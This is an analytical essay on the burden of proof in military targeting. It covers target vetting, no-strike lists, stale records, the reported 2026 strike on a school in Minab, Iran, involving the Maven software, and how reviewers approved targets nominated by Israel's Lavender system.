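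In ordinary target development, too, the target folder has to be complete before the agencies vote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wrote in 2016 that if the database lists a site as inactive, whoever wants to nominate it should first ask the responsible analysts to reassess it. Up to this point, nobody has to prove that a target is invalid.

The agencies then vote. Under the 2016 text, an agency that disagrees "must include rationale for this vote", but one that agrees does not have to give reasons.

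| Vote | When an agency casts it | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Concur | It agrees with the description of the target | Nothing |
| Concur with comments | It agrees, but has found minor errors or has more information | The comments |
| Nonconcur | It disagrees with the description | Its reasons |
| Abstain | It lacks the expertise or intelligence to check | A statement that this is so |

There is a decent case for requiring agencies to explain an objection but not a concurrence. Without an explanation, the nominator can't tell what to fix and the commander has no reasons to weigh, whereas an agency that concurs is adopting reasons already in the folder. But a vote to concur does not show which of those reasons the agency checked, and having to write an explanation may discourage some people from objecting.

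The rule on abstaining probably does more to shift the burden. Suppose the four agencies vet the minibus driver's folder. The National Security Agency has the phone calls and concurs. The other three have nothing of their own on him, so they abstain. The result is one vote in favour and none against. Even if all four abstained, nothing in the 2016 vetting rules would send the folder back to the nominating unit. An agency can vote against only if it has a reason to think the description is wrong, and a lack of proof doesn't count as one.

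The Joint Chiefs included some protection against a misleading record. A command may not log a missing vote as an abstention. It must record its attempts to get the vote and tell the commander, or whoever validates targets in the commander's place, that it did not receive one. The rules also allow, but do not require, a commander who sees three abstentions to demand more evidence before validating the target, which would put the burden of proof back on the nominator.

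Staff who remove a target from a list must record why and when. The agencies do not vet removals, so removing a target takes them less work than adding one.

### No-strike lists

A no-strike list reverses the burden of proof for the places on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the public version of the American rules. Defense Daily describes a later edition as classified, so the current procedure may differ.

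A place gets on the list when somebody reports it. Intelligence and targeting centres have to identify and report protected sites, and the State Department and coalition partners should report where they are operating. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps databases of schools, religious sites and water facilities, among others, and its medical branch does the same for health facilities. Commands should encourage those who report a site to include an accurate outline and estimate how long it will be occupied. An analyst then verifies the report, and the commander for the region approves the list. The Joint Chiefs require protected sites to be located as accurately as targets.

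The burden of getting a place onto the list therefore falls on those who want it spared, or on an agency that happens to notice it. This burden is light for a large hospital that has stood on the same corner for 30 years. But a clinic that opened last month in two rooms of a house may never be listed, because the people who run it may not know the list exists.

Listing a site makes an attack on it harder to justify. Before anyone may strike a listed school, the commander must determine from current intelligence that it has lost its protection, for example because fighters store weapons there, and the regional commander or an authorised deputy must approve the attack. A hospital may also be entitled to a warning and a reasonable time to comply.

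An unlisted building has whatever protection the law of war gives it. The Joint Chiefs define protected sites by their use and make everyone from intelligence analysts to weapons operators responsible for looking for them near a target before firing. Their general guidance contains an explicit presumption for protected sites inside enemy bases, which staff must assume to be protected "unless confirmed otherwise", but none for unlisted buildings. Staff must therefore presume that a clinic in an enemy barracks is protected, but any presumption in favour of the new clinic in the town has to come from the general law.

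Software could make this gap worse if it compared each nomination with the no-strike list, removed any matches and marked the rest "clear". The brick workshop from the first example would pass, because the farm co-operative never reported its tractor shed to anyone. "Clear" would mean only that nobody had listed the building, but a reviewer with 60 folders to get through might well take it as evidence that the building is not protected.

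A no-strike listing can also fail to protect a site when nobody disputes the listing. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The charity had given the hospital's coordinates to US forces, who had put it on the no-strike list. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that the crew had been looking for a government building held by the Taliban, several hundred metres away, and mistook the hospital for it. They had taken off early, without the no-strike data. Their headquarters had the list and received the hospital's coordinates just before the gunship opened fire, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the list.

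The charity had supplied all the evidence anyone could have asked for. Nobody compared the list with the aircraft's coordinates in time, and the strike went ahead. If a rule had forbidden firing until headquarters confirmed that the coordinates matched no listed site, the attack could not have gone ahead without that check. The check would take time, which soldiers under fire on the ground sometimes do not have.

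### Counting the unidentified dead

The same question comes up after a strike, when a force has to record whom it killed. Becker and Shane of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence showed after their deaths that they were innocent. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from leaked documents and an unnamed source, that US forces in Afghanistan routinely recorded bystanders killed in drone strikes as "enemies killed in action". Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union said that this turned the exception in the law into the rule.

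US Special Operations Command declined to comment on The Intercept's findings. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published casualty totals for counterterrorism strikes, stated that men of military age may be non-combatants, and denied that the government deemed all such men near a target to be combatants. But those totals were for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, so they left out Afghanistan, where The Intercept's documents came from. The denial also does not rule out a narrower practice of counting men as combatants when the government could not identify them.

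How easily such a record can be corrected depends on what investigators look at. A Common Dreams (2016) critique of the official summary noted that the government's list of sources did not mention interviews with survivors, witnesses or relatives. These are the people most likely to know that a man who was killed drove a minibus.

Before a strike, by contrast, American rules lean towards counting people of uncertain status as possible civilian casualties. The 2015 no-strike instruction requires planners to include human shields in their casualty estimates if the enemy forced or tricked them into being there, or if their status is unknown. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage asked the Defense Department about a hypothetical case in which people in a Bedouin camp next to a terrorist camp provide food to fighters. Officials replied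 that planners would consider those people when weighing harm to civilians. If The Intercept's account is right, someone whom planners treated as a possible civilian casualty before a strike could be recorded as an enemy killed in action after it.

Recording unidentified dead as enemies can make a force badly misjudge its own accuracy. Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets, 5 were certainly civilians and 60 remain unidentified. Civilians make up 5% of the dead if the force records the 60 as enemies, and 65% if it records them as civilians. Neither figure is likely to be right, and an accurate record would list 5 confirmed civilians and 60 unknown. A force that records all 60 as enemies and then tests its targeting software against those records will probably conclude that the software is far more accurate than it is.

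## How long an old identification stays valid

A finding about what a building is used for can go out of date when tenants leave or armed groups move. Suppose a commander validated a brick workshop as a target two years ago because people were making rockets there, but last winter they left and farmers began keeping their tractors there again. If target records stay valid until someone disproves them, the workshop remains on the list because nobody with access to the database has seen the tractors. If records expire unless someone renews them, the workshop comes off the list on a fixed date and stays off until an analyst reviews it again.

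A standing record makes "still a target" the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. That suits a force with few analysts and targets that rarely change. A lapsing record reverses the default and the burden of proof, but it requires a lot of re-checking, and some real targets will be off the list when the commander wants to strike them.

### How quickly a record goes bad

A standard of proof also limits how long a record stays valid. Suppose analysts were 97% sure when they identified a site, and 2% of such sites change use each year. After *t* years, the chance that the record is still right is 0.97 × 0.98ᵗ. This falls below 95% after about a year and below 90% in just under four years. After ten years it is 79%, and the whole drop from 97% comes from changes in use.

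The result depends heavily on the rate of change. A naval pier will probably still be a naval pier in ten years, but a man's role in an armed group is much less stable. If 20% of such roles changed each year, confidence in an identification would fall from 97% to below 90% in about four months. The 2% and 20% rates are invented, but a force could estimate its own rates by re-checking a random sample of old records and counting how many had changed.

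### The school at Minab

In 2013, satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran, showed a single Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, according to the US news outlet SAN, a fence separated one part from the rest of the base, and that part had its own entrance. The fenced-off part held the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

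Nobody corrected the American target record, which still classified the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. For six years or more, people building a target list would not have seen those remarks.

In February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the region, put the Guard's navy high on its list. Its staff entered the Minab site into Maven, the software that US forces use to assemble and manage targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Los Angeles Times' sources said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.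 People had classified the site years earlier, and the new recommendation seems to have come from that old classification rather than from new analysis by the software.

According to SAN, CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes based on some of those records anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. SAN's opening summary says commanders disregarded warnings about the school site itself, but the details below it refer only to "some" records. It is therefore likely, though not certain, that the school's own record carried a warning.

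The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did not review the site either. Such a review had become routine, though it was not mandatory, and officials blamed the lack of one on staff cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning. The teams would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for lower-risk ways to strike. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

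American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. The provincial governor said the strike on the school came an hour later, according to Amnesty International (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

Counts of the dead vary. Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150, including at least 123 children, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Some of the difference may come from how the figure of 168 was used, because state media applied it to children alone, while Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave it as a total that included teachers and staff (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Amnesty could not speak directly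 to witnesses or families because Iran had shut down the internet.

### Named findings and unnamed officials

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, is the only official body to have published findings. On 17 September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime. In passages quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the panel wrote that the failure to update the databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". It accused the United States of acting recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

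Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission also called the school the "intended point of impact" because missiles had hit it more than once. This rules out a stray missile, but it does not mean that anyone in the chain of command knew the building was a school, and recklessness does not require that knowledge.

The panel has stronger evidence about the building than about what the commanders knew. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the council in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, video and experts, without access to Iran. The report also relied on those witnesses for its account of the Iranian government's killing of protesters. Such evidence can show murals and playgrounds clearly, but not what an officer in Florida knew about a database entry, and the US government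 did not answer the panel's requests. The panel's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

An early Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, said the mission had found that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If this were true, the old record would not have been the only reason for the strike. But the detail remains doubtful, and The Times of Israel's longer account leaves it out.

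Nearly everything known about the inside of the decision comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The school had operated since 2016, behind a wall, and looked like a school | UN mission |
| US forces hit it and aimed at that building | UN mission |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Commanders approved some targets despite warnings of old data | Three unnamed people, through CNN |
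| They did so for expediency, which contributed to the school strike | Two of those three |
| No civilian-harm review took place, and some staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation |
| Palantir was not responsible for the data | A Palantir spokesperson |

The officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had direct access to it, which gives their account considerable weight. But they work for an institution that could blame several parties, including a contractor and a defence secretary who had cut their colleagues' jobs, and outsiders can't tell what the officials left out.

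The Pentagon's own report would settle some of this, but the department had not released it as of mid-October 2026. A preliminary review had pointed to American responsibility by early March, and a full investigation began that month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (2026) reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials say the report has been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* say advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth want to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that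 may not help much while the Pentagon says the report isn't complete.

A second inquiry, into the causes of the strike, may never have started. It would have been the third phase of the damage assessment that staff carry out after a strike. The first two phases, done within a week, confirmed that the US had hit the school. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a CNN report that the Pentagon never authorised the third. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually runs that phase. According to a New York Times report relayed in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), the agency had also supplied the outdated data that Centcom used to produce the coordinates. It would therefore have been examining its own work.

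### People, data and software

The dates point to people and stale data more than to Maven, and a force using paper files could have made the same mistakes. The record was wrong by about 2016, and an analyst had noticed the change by 2019, but the Defense Department made Maven central to its operations only in the year or so before the Los Angeles Times' report. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also knew that some of their records were old.

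The criticism of how Centcom used Maven is that people may have skipped checks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. An analyst who believes the software has already searched for contradictions will take the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence passed a check, even though nobody has checked it.

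Palantir, the company that makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract. Even if Palantir is right on both points, staff could have skipped a check because they thought the software did it. Someone should have told them what Maven did not check. Palantir has former senior officers with security clearances working in Centcom's headquarters, whom staff could have asked.

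If the systems were already marking old records, as reported, it is odd that staff were reportedly waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps the marks were in the databases but did not appear in Maven. Or perhaps staff saw them but expected something more, such as a warning that newer evidence contradicted a record. Software can mark a record as old by reading its date, but to find a contradiction it has to compare the record with newer evidence. Displaying the marks in Maven might help a lot if they never appeared there, but adding more will probably do little if commanders saw them and went ahead.

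If the 2019 note had reached the main database and changed the classification, the school would probably not have been on the list. If somebody had acted on a warning and pulled up recent imagery, the murals and the pitch would probably have been enough to prevent the strike. A contradiction check in Maven would have worked only if the software could read the analyst's note or interpret the imagery. The demand for speed made all of these corrections less likely, though it did not create the wrong record. On present evidence, the note's failure to reach the main database and the decision to go ahead without a review look like the more important causes, and over-reliance on Maven looks like a contributing one. This assessment would change if the unnamed officials turned out to be wrong about the warnings.

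### The re-review function

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a person familiar with the matter. The functions also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the work had already caught some anomalies.

Building this function is sensible because a machine can reread a thousand files the night before an attack, which a team of analysts cannot do. But the only public description of it comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures for how many bad records it misses or how many good ones it flags. It is also unknown whether a flag blocks a strike or only adds another warning that a commander can override. If the 2019 note was in a system that Maven could not search, the function would not have found it.

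It also gives staff a better reason for the expectation that reportedly caused trouble in February. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of all stale records. If the new function catches 70% and the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of what it misses, the force still misses 24% instead of 50%. But if the function catches 40% and the reviewers catch only 10% of the rest, the force misses 54%, slightly more than before.

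### What it costs to heed a warning

An officer at Centcom in the last week of February would have had a very long list of targets, with warnings against some of them. Heeding a warning would presumably have meant finding an analyst, getting a recent image and waiting for an answer. The target might have lost its place in the first wave, and he would have had to explain the gap to superiors who had demanded an overwhelming attack. He could override the warning by approving the target. The public accounts don't describe what else, if anything, an override required.

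The officer would also learn from experience to override warnings about old records. If 2% of sites change use each year, a record that had a 97% chance of being right when it was made has about a 79% chance ten years later. An officer who ignores a hundred warnings about such records will be right about 79 times and may never hear about the other 21, so he could easily conclude that the warnings are a nuisance.

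There is a serious argument for the officer's choice. A surprise attack has only one first day, and ships or missiles that survive it can kill people on the attacker's side, so he might reasonably accept some stale records. But the argument is weak for Minab, where checking the record would mainly have caused a delay. The real target, the Guard's base beside the school, was still there. An analyst who checked would have redrawn the outline to exclude the school, and the base could have stayed on the list while planners considered how to strike it with children next door.

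The warnings imply that somebody had set an age limit, or some other test, for when a record needed review. Yet a record that reached that point was apparently labelled and remained available for a strike.

### Expiry rules and their costs

A rule could make the record unavailable instead. The rules and numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose a command has 10,000 target records and selects 1,000 for the first day of a war, and 300 of them are overdue for review. A full re-check takes an analyst two hours, while looking at one recent image takes ten minutes.

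| Rule | An overdue record that nobody acts on | Re-checking | Effect at Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Stays available | None required | The school stays on the list |
| Every record lapses after a year | Drops out | 20,000 hours a year | Probably caught by 2018 |
| Overdue records need a full re-check once selected | Drops out of the attack | 600 hours before the first day | Probably caught in February 2026 |
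| Overdue records need one recent image once selected | Drops out of the attack | 50 hours before the first day | Probably caught in February 2026 |
| A contrary note suspends the record | An unanswered note keeps it suspended | 200 hours a year, if 1% of records attract a note | Caught in 2019, if the systems are connected |

Annual renewal would occupy 12 or 13 analysts full time, mostly on sites that nobody will ever attack. A three-year interval would cut this to about four analysts but leave more errors in place. Varying the interval would make more sense, with a long one for piers and runways and a short one for buildings in towns. Renewal must also require new evidence. If an analyst can renew a record by confirming that the old file is in order, a mistaken identification can get a new date without being corrected. The interval should therefore run from the date of the latest evidence,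 not the latest signature.

Checking only the selected targets takes far less work in total, but analysts would have to do it just when the command needs them for everything else. The 600 hours would occupy 25 analysts for two days of 12-hour shifts. If they don't finish, valid targets will be dropped. With overdue records averaging eight years old and 2% of sites changing use each year, about 255 of the 300 would still have the same use.

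The ten-minute look seems the best use of analysts' time. The same 25 analysts could check all 300 sites in two hours. If they caught two-thirds of the 45 changed sites, they would find 30 bad records in 50 hours of work. But many changes don't show from above. An image would have shown the school's painted walls, but perhaps not that a family had moved into a former command post, so buildings in towns may still need the full check.

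Suspending a record when someone contradicts it would take far less work than renewing every record each year, and it would have used what the 2019 analyst already knew. It would not catch changes that nobody notices, and it needs the connection between systems that was missing. An enemy could also exploit it by painting murals on a barracks. The suspension should therefore prompt a check and end when the check is done, so that the enemy gains only a delay.

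Some commanders will need a way to override any of these rules, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire. Whether they override or check will depend mainly on how much effort each takes. Suppose a general has to open and approve each overdue record separately, which takes five minutes. Overriding all 300 would then take 25 hours of the general's time, while looking at the images would take 50 hours of analysts' time. Most commanders would order the images. If one signature can cover the whole batch, overriding is once again the easier choice.

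No-strike entries shouldn't lapse in the same way. When a target record expires, the building isn't struck until someone checks it, but if a hospital's no-strike entry expired, the hospital would lose a protection because nobody had renewed the entry.

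## What approving and rejecting take in the Israeli and American systems

Soldiers, officials and journalists have described how reviewers approve machine-nominated targets in two systems, but they have said very little about how reviewers reject them. Israel's military used the first system, Lavender, to find suspected fighters in Gaza. The second, Maven Smart System, is the American software used for the target lists for Iran, including the list that contained the school at Minab.

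### Israel's rules before October 2023

For years before the war, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept a "target bank" of coordinates for tunnels, flats and people linked to Hamas and Hezbollah. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank. If an analyst found only one source, the finding stayed out of the bank without anyone having to argue against it.

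This was slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that software then produced 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had written in a book that AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in making targets, a bottleneck that included checking them.

The software included Habsora, or "the Gospel", which proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scored each person on how likely he was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the score, as did often changing phone numbers and addresses. A change of address is weak evidence of membership, because war drives people out of their homes. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from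 human work to confirm a Lavender prediction.

### The account of Lavender in +972 Magazine

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, gave the first detailed account of the system. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked. The staff found that it was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then gave officers blanket permission to adopt its lists. After that, officers were to treat its output much like an order. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, Abraham writes that officers did not have to check thoroughly why the software chose someone or look at the raw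 intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who spoke of "just a few seconds" and said staff had done more checks at first.

If this is right, a reviewer approved a target by confirming that he was a man. The only ground for rejection these officers described was that the target was a woman, presumably because the armed groups' fighters are men and a woman's name meant the software had made a mistake. This check catches few errors. If 90 of every 100 people are correctly flagged and two of the ten mistakes are women, rejecting those two raises the share of correct targets from 90% to about 92% and leaves eight men wrongly on the list.

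It is unclear what would have happened to a reviewer who spent an hour on a name and rejected it because the evidence was weak. He would have gone against something close to an order, but in their published accounts the officers mention no form he had to fill in and no reprimand.

The account helps to explain the 90% figure. The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already picked, so the figure should be the share of its nominations that were right, which is what a reviewer needs to know. The sample was also large enough for a useful estimate. If they checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true rate was probably between about 86% and 93%.

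The meaning of "affiliation" is a bigger problem, because Hamas also governed Gaza and someone affiliated with it might be a clerk. The 90% figure also holds only for the cut-off score in use when staff drew the sample. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, discuss Lavender's threshold as something its users could adjust, and IEMed (2025) warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. According to the sources that Elliott summarises in *Expedient or Reckless?*, Unit 8200 widened the search criteria in the first weeks of the war, and the software went on to recommend 37,000 men. If the unit widened the criteria after staff drew the sample, the 90% figure no longer applied. Even if it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those men would have been there by mistake, though the army did not necessarily strike everyone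 on the list.

In effect, the army reviewed a few hundred names and approved the rest based on that review. Reviewing a sample is a reasonable way to decide whether software is worth using, but it can't identify which one in ten names is wrong.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing legal, humanitarian and operational considerations. The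 IDF also says that each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, and that a person's presence in Lavender can never be the sole basis for targeting him.

The statement makes clear who must act but is vague about how much they must do. It gives no number of sources or minimum time, and it does not cover what an analyst, officer or commander must do to reject a target.

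"Independent" is also ambiguous. When Habsora suggests a building, the analyst must examine the suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and of other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could meet this requirement by rereading the intercepts the software had used. That would provide an independent judgement of the same evidence, whereas the old target bank required independent evidence.

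The IDF describes the regulations "in force", which leaves open what applied in October 2023. It told the Guardian that its legal practice had not changed during the war, but that statement concerns who counts as a lawful target. An army could keep the same definition and still require less proof that a particular man meets it.

### What the two accounts have in common

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, compared the military's account with the officers' in April 2024 and found that they overlap. Both describe software that collects and sorts data on people, with a human between its output and a strike. The IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He attributes the differences to the military describing how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war.

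He also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend the process. They say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the software's recommendations in a "target room". Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and send it back. This is the most direct public statement that rejections happen in the Israeli system, but it includes no rejection rate or description of what the lawyer or commander had to do.

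Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected in the comments under Elliott's article that Elliott had treated unnamed sources as completely accurate. The complaint is fair, since six officers' accounts can't establish what hundreds of reviewers did. But other journalists have since gathered similar testimony.

Two of the more than a dozen people interviewed by The Washington Post said that the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required fell from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

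The Post also reported that vetting a nomination from Habsora or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds can't have been the rule everywhere. Outsiders can't tell whether the Post's unnamed sources include some of Abraham's. If they do, the account of the male-only check has less support than two independent reports would give it.

More recent testimony is about the people involved as well as the software. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarised interviews by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in which a veteran called A. described reservists with no intelligence background joining the Targeting Directorate. He said that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target, though some of them were fighters. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that The New York Times interviewed more than 100 people and found that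 the army struck targets on less intelligence than in previous conflicts.

Together, these reports make it very likely that Israel loosened its corroboration rules after 7 October 2023. The evidence that reviewers generally checked only the target's sex is much weaker.

Dropping the corroboration requirement altogether also shifts the burden of proof. An analyst can then approve a man even if she finds nothing about him beyond his score, which she couldn't do under a two-source rule.

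According to the Post, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from people. A commander who wanted to be stricter with machine nominations therefore could not have picked them out. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there is no indication of a process for correcting the model while it is in use. If there is none, the model might soon nominate a man again after a reviewer has rejected him.

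In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The argument is persuasive if an approval record contains only a name and a time, because a 20-second check would then look the same as a five-hour one. But outsiders can't tell what the IDF records, because it has not let them examine its systems.

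### Maven, from detection to strike order

The Israeli evidence doesn't necessarily apply to the United States. American officials who had studied the Israeli approach told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" further than their own forces, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026).

Maven Smart System shows data from drones, satellites, intercepts and other sources on a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the target, and the system proposes aircraft or weapons that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving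 the program.

Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, presented this as a revolution in March 2026. He said the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections by hand from one to the next. Those transfers mostly wasted time, and nobody had designed them as checks. But each one made another person look at the target, and some of those people may have noticed a mistake.

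Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether such a merger is dangerous. Elliott writes about Fire Factory, an Israeli tool that seems to combine target development with the choice of weapon. Elliott wants a firewall between the staff who identify targets and the staff who strike them, so that "the killers are not also deciding who should be killed". Cox thinks this misunderstands targeting. In his experience, intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason, and separating them would lead to more missed targets and more harm to civilians. Both could be right, since people can share a room and a screen while the software still requires a different person to approve the strike. CSIS does not say whether Maven requires this.

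CSIS also mentions no button or form for rejecting a detection or refusing a strike. The omission is not evidence that rejecting is difficult, because a demonstration meant to show speed would be unlikely to include a rejection.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human. Maven was replacing people with computers at three of these points and turning the human into a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson gathered this in 2023 and 2024, so the count may have changed. She also pointed out that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not promise a human in the loop. She thinks this wording implies something more like supervision.

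### Accepting a detection and approving a strike

The best-known description of an American reviewer at work comes from Manson's book on Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes her account of an officer "concurring with the algorithm’s conclusions in a rapid staccato: ‘Accept. Accept. Accept.’" GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes him as an army artillery targeter who had begun as a sceptic and could see little of why the software had flagged each item.

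The man in this passage is accepting detections, not approving strikes. A reviewer who accepts a detection agrees with the software about what is in the yellow box. Approving a strike is a separate decision, in which a commander judges that the object is a lawful target and that his forces should attack it now. Correctly identifying an object as a lorry, for example, does not by itself entitle anyone to bomb it.

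A label may give the commander very little information. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson recalled that Microsoft early on found finer distinctions too hard and had its algorithms sort everything into people and vehicles. The difference between a weapon on a shoulder and a basket of groceries can be three pixels. Accepting the label "person" did not help the commander decide whether that person was a fighter. The algorithms have improved since then.

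The two decisions were entirely separate in American support for Ukraine, where the Americans judged what an object was and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. From 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", 267 of them on its busiest day, according to Kraus. In one case the Ukrainians hit what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after hearing about it.

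Fast acceptance can still affect what gets struck. If the targeter accepts a wrong label, the next person sees an object that a human has already confirmed, and has less reason to check it. How much this matters depends on what happens between the click and the strike order, which the public accounts leave out. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the military should disclose how short these decisions have become, and whether people would second-guess the machine or themselves first.

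Maven's early history includes one clear rejection, though of the whole system rather than a single target. Special operators in Somalia tried the first algorithms, found them useless and disconnected them. Even after the software began to help, more than half of its detections were wrong.

### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. The official said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had then raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media gives the same figures for targets that the system can "process", and CSIS cites the fivefold rise as an increase in "targeting speed". These are different claims, because staff can process a target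 without anyone striking it. All three seem to rely on one unnamed official, whose agency helped build the technology.

No published figure shows American forces striking 5,000 targets in a day. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and about 11,000 in the first month, an average of roughly 350 a day. The 5,000 figure is best read as a claim about capacity.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that in the 2003 Iraq war, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. On those numbers, the labour per target fell by a factor of more than 1,000. He did not say whether that one person's work included checking that the targets were valid.

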